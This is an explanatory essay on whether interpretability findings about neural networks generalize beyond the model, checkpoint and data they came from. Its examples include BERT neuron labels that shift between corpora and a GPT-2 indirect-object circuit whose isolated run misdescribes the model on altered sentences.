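# Do interpretability findings hold beyond the model, checkpoint and data they came from?

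## What it means to assume a finding about a model holds elsewhere

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by describing the computations inside them. It mostly studies language models, which are networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies that trace a task through a language model look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. Their conclusions tend to be worded as claims about language models in general, so readers naturally assume that they also apply to larger models, later versions, models trained from a different random start, and kinds of text that nobody tested.

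In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives an invented but typical example. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", some part of a model has to link "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". A researcher looks for that part in Pythia-14M, a very small public model with six layers and four attention heads per layer. The researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 seem responsible, and publishes a paper reporting them as "noun phrase heads".

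Suppose the abstract then concludes that language models track noun phrases with dedicated attention heads. This extends a finding about two of twenty-four heads, in the finished version of one small model tested on English sentences, to every language model. The conclusion may be true, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of it would hold if the same model were retrained from a different random start, let alone in a bigger model. Generalizing from English to language is also a stretch. Biderman and colleagues note that training data is often at least 90% English, while papers on the resulting models seldom limit their claims to English.

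### The parts of a model and the tests researchers run on them

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, one list per token, and passes on a changed version. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A second set of numbers, the weights, determines how each layer changes what it receives. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the finished model runs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the whole process in one line, for an input $x$, weights $\theta$ and layers $l = 1, \dots, L$:

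$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big)$$

The last activation, $a^{(L)}$, is the output. An activation depends on both the input and the weights, so a true statement about activations can become false when either changes.

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. An attention head is a larger component that moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much information to take from each earlier token. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step to improve the model's predictions. The seed is the random starting point of a training run, so two seeds produce two different models from the same training setup. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of the run.

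Researchers often begin studying what a part of a model does with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction back through neuroscience, where visual category can be read from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.

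Ablation disables a component to see which behaviour gets worse. Some projects overwrite the component's output with zeros and others with its average over a dataset, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores an activation, then runs the model on a second prompt with the stored value in place and compares the outputs. Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one shows whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way shows whether the behaviour needs it, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains.

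A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph said to carry out a task. Its faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour, and the ideal score is 1. That score also depends on how the experimenter disables everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six such choices, including the replacement value and the token positions affected, and argues that existing evaluations are sensitive to all six.

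All these tests use a particular set of prompts, which covers only some of the text the model could read. Joshi and colleagues say that if an intervention makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports the claim that intervening at that point in the model changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal.

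Three standard tests can support a role for a model component that does not carry over to another prompt, even in the same model with the same weights, as Quirke (2026) found in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Quirke identified five attention heads that mattered for sums with clock times. Ablating them lowered log-probability by 1.875 nats on those prompts and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, and a probe could read the type of task from the heads. Quirke then tested whether the leading head carried an instruction to add by inserting its activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the activation came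 from a prompt asking for the same computation as the target. The head was carrying the general context of the prompt, not an instruction to add. Quirke ran this full comparison on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so some other component may well carry a portable instruction.

### Stationarity, in statistics and in trained networks

Statisticians have a word for a process that stays the same as one moves along it. A sequence of observations is strictly stationary if the joint distribution of any group of them is unchanged by a shift in time. In symbols, close to those in Carnegie Mellon University's *Stationary One-Parameter Processes*, for any times $t_1, \dots, t_k$ and any shift $\tau$,

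$$\mathcal{L}(X_{t_1}, \dots, X_{t_k}) = \mathcal{L}(X_{t_1+\tau}, \dots, X_{t_k+\tau})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution. The observations may depend on one another, as today's temperature depends on yesterday's. What may not change is the rule that generates them. The attraction of the condition is that it lets a statistician learn about stretches of the process nobody has recorded from the stretch that somebody has.

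The strict condition is too strong for everyday work. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* gives the usual substitute, which requires only that the mean, the variance and the autocovariance (a measure of how observations a given distance apart vary together) stay constant over time. Other properties of the process may change.

For trained networks, the assumption of stationarity has to be weakened further. Training step, model size, seed, training data and slice of inputs all take the place of time, and a model as a whole cannot stay the same across them. Training changes the weights at every step, and a model with 410 million weights has no weight-by-weight counterpart with 160 million. Only a stated property can stay the same. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the term "semantic drift" for one way a property can change, in which the meaning of an internal representation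 shifts from one layer or checkpoint to another.

Let $s$ be the setting, the full specification of where a researcher made a finding: architecture, size, seed, training data, checkpoint and input slice. Let $F(s)$ be the finding, the value of some stated property in that setting. The stationarity assumption is then

$$F(s') = F(s)$$

for settings $s'$ that nobody has examined. If $F$ is a measured quantity, the equals sign needs a tolerance. Whoever makes the claim should also say which settings $s'$ they have in mind, because a property may be constant across seeds and vary with size. And a test is easiest to read when it changes one part of the setting at a time. Comparing two models from different laboratories usually changes the data, the architecture and the seed together, so a difference between them has no obvious cause.

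Whether the assumption is plausible depends on the choice of $F$. If $F$ is the list of head numbers for the noun phrase heads, there is no reason to expect the assumption to hold, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, and shuffling a layer's heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model does. If $F$ is the layer, the assumption might hold for another seed. If $F$ is the statement that some attention head does this job, it might hold for many models. Biderman and colleagues likewise object to claims such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects", which in their view describe an accident of implementation. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for the level of description at which an explanation stays stable, even if the individual components below it change.

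One can nearly always make the assumption true by making $F$ vaguer, but $F$ can then become too vague to be useful. "Some part of the network matters for noun phrases" is true of every model that handles noun phrases, but it doesn't help anyone monitor or edit one.

The word "stationarity" already has a narrower use in interpretability, where time means position in the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sparse combination of learned features. It shows that their standard training objective treats the features at each token position as independent draws from one fixed distribution. But real activations grow more complex as a text goes on, and the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance at a given position. That study varies the position in the text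 and keeps the weights fixed. In the wider sense of stationarity, position is one part of the input slice, and a finding can hold at every position in one checkpoint and fail in the next checkpoint.

### Sampling error and change between settings

A finding may also fail to recur for a duller reason, which is that the first measurement was noisy. Suppose $F(s)$ is the drop in accuracy after ablating a head, and a researcher estimates it from $n$ sentences. With $\hat F(s)$ for the estimate, the error in applying it to another setting has two parts:

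$$\hat F(s) - F(s') = \big[\hat F(s) - F(s)\big] + \big[F(s) - F(s')\big]$$

The first bracket is sampling error within the setting. If the sentences are independent draws from the slice, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The second bracket is the change between settings, and adding sentences from the original slice does not reduce it. Suppose the estimated drop on 2,000 sentences is 30 percentage points, give or take 1. Ten times as many sentences would narrow the margin to about a third of a point, but would not show whether the drop in another seed is 30 points or 3. The confidence intervals in a paper usually cover only the first bracket.

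Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, built a set of models to measure both. Their subject was BERT, a Google language model that thousands of papers had examined, mostly through a few released checkpoints. Such papers, they argued, support conclusions about one artifact, while readers want to know about the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT 25 times over, varying only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples. If $L(S)$ is the expected performance of the model from seed $S$, the quantity that describes the procedure is the average over seeds, $\theta = \mathbb{E}[L(S)]$, which they estimate from $n_s$ seeds as

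$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_s} \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} \hat L(S_j)$$

To estimate the uncertainty of $\hat\theta$, they repeatedly resample both the seeds and the test examples, with replacement, and measure how much the estimate varies. With only one seed, this method can't measure the variation between seeds, however large the test set. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 models trained from different seeds. But it beat all of them on one benchmark of question pairs and did worse than all of them on a reading comprehension benchmark. Slight differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Either way, someone who knew only the original would have had a skewed idea of what the training recipe produces.

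Averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as another source of sampling error, which more seeds will reduce. This works because seeds are random draws that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. It does not work for model families, because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. Trott (2025) observes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the models that exist reflect particular research and commercial interests. Averaging also hides differences between seeds because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, it treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. For example, if half the seeds solve a task one way and half another way, the average describes neither method.

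Assuming that a finding holds elsewhere raises the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in 1739. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. That inference assumes, in Hume's words, that "instances, of which we have had no experience, must resemble those" already observed. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle. Logic alone cannot establish it, because nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from past experience already assumes it. The equation $F(s') = F(s)$ is a uniformity principle for one property of one kind of object. Testing it in a new setting shows whether it holds there, but extending the result to the next untested setting again relies on induction.

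### When two models have "the same" mechanism

If $s$ and $s'$ differ only in their sentences, it is fairly clear that the same finding would mean the same head doing the same thing. Two different models have no heads in common, so it is not at all clear what would count as the same finding in both. Inspired by neuroscientists, who compare cells across animals whose brains all differ in detail, Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which components of different models might match.

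The functional axis is the most basic. Two models' noun phrase attention heads correspond functionally if removing them impairs each model's processing of noun phrases in a similar way, wherever the heads are. On the developmental axis, components correspond if they appear at a similar point in training, for example after each model has been trained on about 2 billion tokens. On the positional axis, components correspond if they are in the same place, either absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always halfway through the layers).

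An ability can develop at a similar time in different training runs but depend on heads in different layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), by Rivière and Trott, followed how Pythia-14M learns to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, then repeated the analysis on versions of the model trained with other random seeds. The ability developed along much the same course every time, but the layer containing the key heads differed. Trott's measurements of heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia model, show a similar pattern.

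Components correspond relationally if they stand in similar relations to other components. Induction heads, the standard example, continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. They work with a head that looks one token back, so a researcher who finds one kind of head in a new model can look for the other. The configurational axis, the last of the five, concerns whether heads with a given function occupy the same region of weight-space in every model. It is the most speculative axis, and Trott knows of no study that has checked it, even for induction heads.

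Trott calls functional agreement probably the only strictly necessary condition for saying that two circuits implement the same function, but agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement on them can be informative. If two models acquire the same function at different times, for example, one can ask what else about them differs. Anyone who says that a finding replicates in another model therefore needs to add in which respect. A monitoring tool that reads layer 4 needs positional agreement as well as functional agreement.

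A second objection is that some research never aimed to generalise. An auditor who wants to know whether one deployed model is safe doesn't need to test other seeds, but still needs to know whether a finding holds on other inputs. Trott answers that the field as a whole does aim at general claims, and points to the universality hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits. Its early proponents, whom Trott quotes, imagined that if it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those stopped changing every year. Evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the overwhelming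 majority of the research concerns transformers, the dominant architecture, and so does not separate what is specific to them from what is general.

Universality compares different networks, while the stationarity assumption also covers two checkpoints from one training run and two kinds of text given to one checkpoint. For example, two models could learn the same circuit and both stop using it when the wording changes. Universality would then hold for that circuit, but the finding would not carry over to the new wording.

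Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a more formal way to decide whether two models share a mechanism, without having to say what the mechanism is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this principle, they make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the explanation intact. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble the other model's. If the two models share an explanation, a model's own variants should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If its own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

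They first tried this on small networks that they had programmed by hand to recognise permutations. Pairs of networks that sorted in different ways scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. They then compared language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models (a family from OpenAI) and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

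If such scores prove reliable, a researcher could study a small model and have some grounds for applying the result to a large one. For now, the method depends on earlier studies, which Sun and Toneva used to identify the components outside each circuit before making the variants. Their conclusion also rests on 200 sentences of one type. It shows that Pythia models of different sizes share a way of completing those sentences, but doesn't yet show whether they work alike on other tasks.

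## BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the text

The simplest test of the stationarity assumption keeps the model fixed and changes only its input text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on one released version of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They wanted to know whether single neurons represent concepts that a person could name. Using a common method, they found the sentences in a large collection that activated a given neuron most strongly, then looked for something those sentences had in common.

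The text that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer changed with the dataset, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences all began with a date and were about a football stadium, a pilot in the Battle of Britain and the manager of the band Queen. In a collection of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora text would have had good reason to report that the neuron responded to song titles.

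### Neurons compared with random directions

BERT's last layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, one per neuron. The list can be pictured as a point $x$ in a space with 768 axes. Any direction $v$ in that space gives every sentence a score:

$$\langle x, v \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{768} x_i v_i$$

If $v$ is 1 in position 221 and 0 everywhere else, the score is the activation of neuron 221. If the entries of $v$ are random, the score is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, and there is no obvious reason for it to be meaningful.

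Bolukbasi and colleagues scored 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 random extracts from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. Annotators then read sentences in sets of ten, with two people reading each set, and noted any property that several sentences shared. Some sets held the ten highest-scoring sentences for one of 25 neurons or one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets were random samples. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or randomly sampled.

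| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random samples of sentences seldom had patterns, so the patterns in the top sentences were not just general themes of the corpus. But they often changed from one corpus to the next. After the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing, each neuron still had an average of 2.5 patterns across the four corpora.

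The top sentences for individual neurons showed patterns no more often than those for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If training had given individual neurons meanings of their own, we would expect them to show patterns more often. So a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is one of the units in which the model represents language. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a standing problem with the method and trace it to work published in 2014.

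The samples were small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. Treating the sets as independent gives standard 95% intervals of about 61% to 91% for the neurons and 66% to 91% for the random directions. Neurons could therefore have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. The gap between either group and the random samples is much too large to be chance.

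### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers a particular part of English and occupies its own region of BERT's space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only the 768 numbers BERT produces for it. On this account, the top ten sentences for a direction are the most extreme points in a different cluster for each corpus.

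Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to resemble one another whatever the direction means. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are mostly alpine and German-speaking, and the ten northernmost in Japan include snowy fishing ports, but "north" means neither.

To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each top sentence's similarities to its nearest neighbours in the whole space with its similarities to the other sentences in the top ten. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns arise mainly from such local clustering, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that clustering contributes. The difference was not significant at the 5% level in either Wikipedia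 corpus alone, and a direction with one real meaning would also have similar sentences at its far end.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. In the Quora text, the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% and then 10% of the questions.

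The remaining cause is annotator error. People see patterns that aren't there, and some do it more than others. The six annotators averaged from a little over half a pattern per set to 1.6. The random samples give a rough idea of how much this matters, because if imagination alone produced the patterns, those samples would have had about as many as the top tens.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

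These explanations leave open whether any direction in BERT has a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the model might represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, say.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but only within the region that one corpus occupies. Elsewhere the same direction has no such meaning.
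- A local concept has no direction at all. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, but no line through the space leads to steadily more of them.

Only a global concept would justify applying a neuron's label from one corpus to another. The researchers looked for such concepts using word counts as a proxy. They sorted the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. If the groups were in random order, a word would pass this check 2 times in $5!$, or 1.7% of the time. They ran the check for every neuron with each of the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in each corpus.

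Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-token pairs passed, far more than chance would produce. Between 7.4% and 10.9% passed in both of any two corpora, with the highest figure for the two corpora from Wikipedia. Only 1.9% passed in all four.

Some of this drop is expected, because a pair is less likely to pass in both corpora than in one. In the novels 27.0% of pairs passed, and in the Quora questions 27.8%. If the two results were unrelated, about 7.5% of pairs would pass in both, and 9.2% did. A steady trend in the novels therefore only weakly predicts a steady trend on Quora. When a pair had a steady trend in both, though, the two trends usually ran in the same direction. Of all pairs, 7.8% rose in both or fell in both, about twice the share expected if the corpora were unrelated.

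Across all four corpora, 1.6% of pairs agreed in direction, compared with less than 0.1% expected from unrelated corpora, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. The tokens that most often followed them were the quotation mark and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which suggests the directions reflect grammar and style more than topics like song titles.

The check is also strict, so it probably overstates how much changes between corpora. A token that occurs 100 times appears about 20 times in each group, and chance alone can easily change that count by four, so a weak but real trend will often fail the check.

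### The same problem in image networks

Neuron labels also depend on the data in computer vision, where software can assign them without annotators looking for patterns. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Network Dissection, a popular labelling method that uses images in which people have already marked the objects. For each neuron, the method picks the object whose marked areas best match the areas where the neuron is most active. It measures the match with the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap between the two areas divided by the size of their union.

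Researchers labelled 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, once using an image collection called ADE20k and once using another called Pascal. About half of the neurons received very different labels (60 in their paper's main text, 69 in its appendix). Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Others kept similar labels, such as neuron 9, which went from "plant" to "potted plant".

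A neuron with two real meanings could produce such a switch, but only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels. Some of the labels were also weak. Neuron 257 scored 0.042 for "tent" in ADE20k, just above the threshold, and 0.279 for "bus" in Pascal. In cases like this, one image collection may have lacked good examples of what the neuron responds to, so the method assigned the closest label available.

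The two collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images similar to the ones the network learned from. Choosing text in the same way would not have settled what neuron 221 means, because BERT learned from both Wikipedia and novels, and the neuron's apparent meaning differed between them.

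### Whether the strongest activations are to blame

In 2025 another group suggested a further cause. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that the choice of data matters, but they believe the BERT illusion also arose because the researchers looked only at the strongest activations. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that activate a neuron strongly and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the proposed concept. Reading the top sentences amounts to measuring what they call recall, which ignores every input outside $A$. The Jaccard index does not:

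$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{Jaccard index} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" has a recall of 1 and a Jaccard index of 1. The label "animal" is too broad, but its recall is also 1 because all three pictures that activate the neuron show animals. Its Jaccard index is only 0.5.

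They turned this into a general test by taking the correct label for a neuron, applying it to randomly chosen extra inputs until it covered twice as many, and checking whether the score fell. Across neurons from several vision and language models, recall fell for none of them and the Jaccard index fell for 99.8%. The same weakness would affect labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now study instead of single neurons.

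This argument implies that the song-title label for neuron 221 may have been wrong even for Quora. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are about songs, and the neuron responds strongly to 100 of them and to no other questions. Recall is then perfect, but the Jaccard index is 0.1, because the neuron does not respond strongly to the other 900 questions about songs. On this account, the only change between Quora and Wikipedia was in which bad label looked convincing.

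Research on other networks makes this plausible. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, disabled the neurons of an image network one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed on each picture. The 15 pictures that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.258% of its total effect on average, and even the top tenth of all pictures accounted for only 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes something similar in language models, where different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range.

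This could also explain part of the BERT result. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two corpora, their activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. The song questions and the dated sentences may have come from different parts of neuron 221's range. If so, someone who looked at the whole range in a mixed collection could have found both.

But the strongest activations can't be the whole explanation, because the word counts cover a neuron's full range, from the lowest fifth of sentences to the highest, and most of the trends in one corpus were still missing from the next. That check is strict, but noise is unlikely to explain all of the missing trends. The labels in the vision study also changed, even though Network Dissection uses the Jaccard index, which passes the 2025 test. This evidence is limited because the method counts a neuron as active only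 in the top 0.5% of its activations, so it also neglects most of the range.

A better score also doesn't solve the problem of random directions. A label might fit an arbitrary mixture of neurons well across its whole range, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a good fit doesn't show that the model uses the mixture.

Oikarinen and colleagues make their point about BERT in a paragraph of an appendix and did not rerun the experiment. A rerun could separate the two explanations by scoring each label against all the sentences in the corpus that suggested it, and then against the other three corpora. A low score on the original corpus would mean that the label was never right. If the label scored high there but low on the others, that would mean it was right only for the original corpus.

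Such checks used to be expensive because people had to judge many inputs that barely activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a method for choosing which inputs to show people and combining their answers. The method cut the estimated cost of one large study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720.

Checks that use only one dataset take less work but can miss this problem. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) measures a label's stability by drawing 100 random resamples from one dataset and labelling the neuron afresh each time. This estimates the sampling error within that dataset, but a neuron could get the same label in every resample of the Quora questions and the label could still fail on Wikipedia.

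Mixing several kinds of text from the start is a better safeguard. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes this approach, drawing its examples from a collection of many smaller datasets, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one of them. The mixture therefore helps only if the researcher also checks where the top examples came from.

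## A GPT-2 circuit tested on altered sentences

Ten sentences that activate a neuron are weak evidence of what it does. The evidence for circuits is stronger, because researchers find and test them by intervening on the model. But the best-known circuit in a language model described that model badly when researchers changed the sentences slightly.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, while trying to explain how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. They made their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

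They measured the model's preference for the right name with the logit difference, which for this sentence is

$$\log p(\text{Mary}) - \log p(\text{John})$$

When the logit difference is 0, the two names are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

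### The heads and their algorithm

A simple procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this algorithm, and they sorted those 26 into seven types. In the table, 3.0 means head 0 of layer 3, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

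| Head type | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which also signals the repeat |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, read these signals and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
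| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over much of the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

The S-Inhibition heads mostly pass on which position to avoid and, to a lesser extent, which name. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences where only the names or only the positions had changed. The position signal accounted for about 2.31 units of the logit difference and the name signal for about 0.99. The position seems to be relative, because outputs from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well.

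"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by running it alone, with the output of every head outside it replaced by an average. The average was taken over sentences built from the same templates but with three different names, because an average over the task's own sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice. Run this way, the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference.

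A harder test revealed gaps in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, disabling some of its heads should do the same damage in the circuit as in the whole model. This held for most sets of heads, but an automated search found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Inserting "Mary was happy" after the first clause makes the sequence of names John, Mary, Mary, John. Step 2 then removes both names, so step 3 has nothing left to output.

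Wang and colleagues tested the whole model on sentences like this. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23.4% of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the wrong name scored higher only 0.4% of the time, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The algorithm correctly predicted that the model would do worse. But if the model had eliminated both names, as the algorithm implies, it should have done no better than chance, and GPT-2 small was still right about three times in four. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", and acknowledged that their analysis didn't cover this.

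They did not run the isolated circuit on these sentences, but Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 200 prompts of each of three types. The base prompts follow the original format. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, as in the example above, and TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

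| | Base prompts | DoubleIO prompts | TripleIO prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better on the altered prompts than the model it was supposed to explain, even though it should have failed on them. The model's typical preference for the right name dropped from about 33 to 1 on the base prompts to 3.4 to 1 on the TripleIO prompts, while the circuit's barely changed, from 23 to 1 to 24 to 1. Someone who saw only the circuit's results would have wrongly predicted that repeating "Mary" makes no difference to the model.

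### How the knockout supplies the right name

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the procedure for running it alone. They call the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject, here "John". On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

1. In the whole model, the Duplicate Token heads are active at the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so they flag both names as repeats.
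2. Both signals reach the S-Inhibition heads. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two names, which steers the Name Movers away from "Mary" as well as "John" and makes the model less sure.
3. The circuit includes the path through the Duplicate Token heads only from the second "John", because no other name was repeated in the original sentences. The knockout replaces the signal from the second "Mary" with an average that carries no information about this sentence's names.
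4. "John" is now the only name flagged as a repeat. Head 8.6 attends to it more than twice as much as to the second "Mary", and the Name Movers copy "Mary".

A third "Mary" makes no difference to the circuit, because the knockout removes that signal too.

To run the circuit, the experimenter must mark the position of the subject's second mention. Since the subject is always the wrong answer, this label in effect identifies the wrong name for the circuit. In the original sentences, the subject is the only repeated name, so the original test couldn't show that the circuit depended on the label.

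The attention patterns support this account. Nainani and colleagues divided each head's attention to the position that favours the right answer by its attention to the position that favours the wrong answer. In heads 3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and 8.6, this ratio was close to 1 in the whole model and clearly higher in the isolated circuit. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favoured the second "John" even in the whole model, which may be why the model still usually finds the right name.

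The knockout method also affects the score on the original sentences. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that the circuit's median score rises well above 100% when researchers cut individual connections instead of whole heads and follow the token positions specified in the circuit. This version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a respectable average was partly the result of high and low scores cancelling out.

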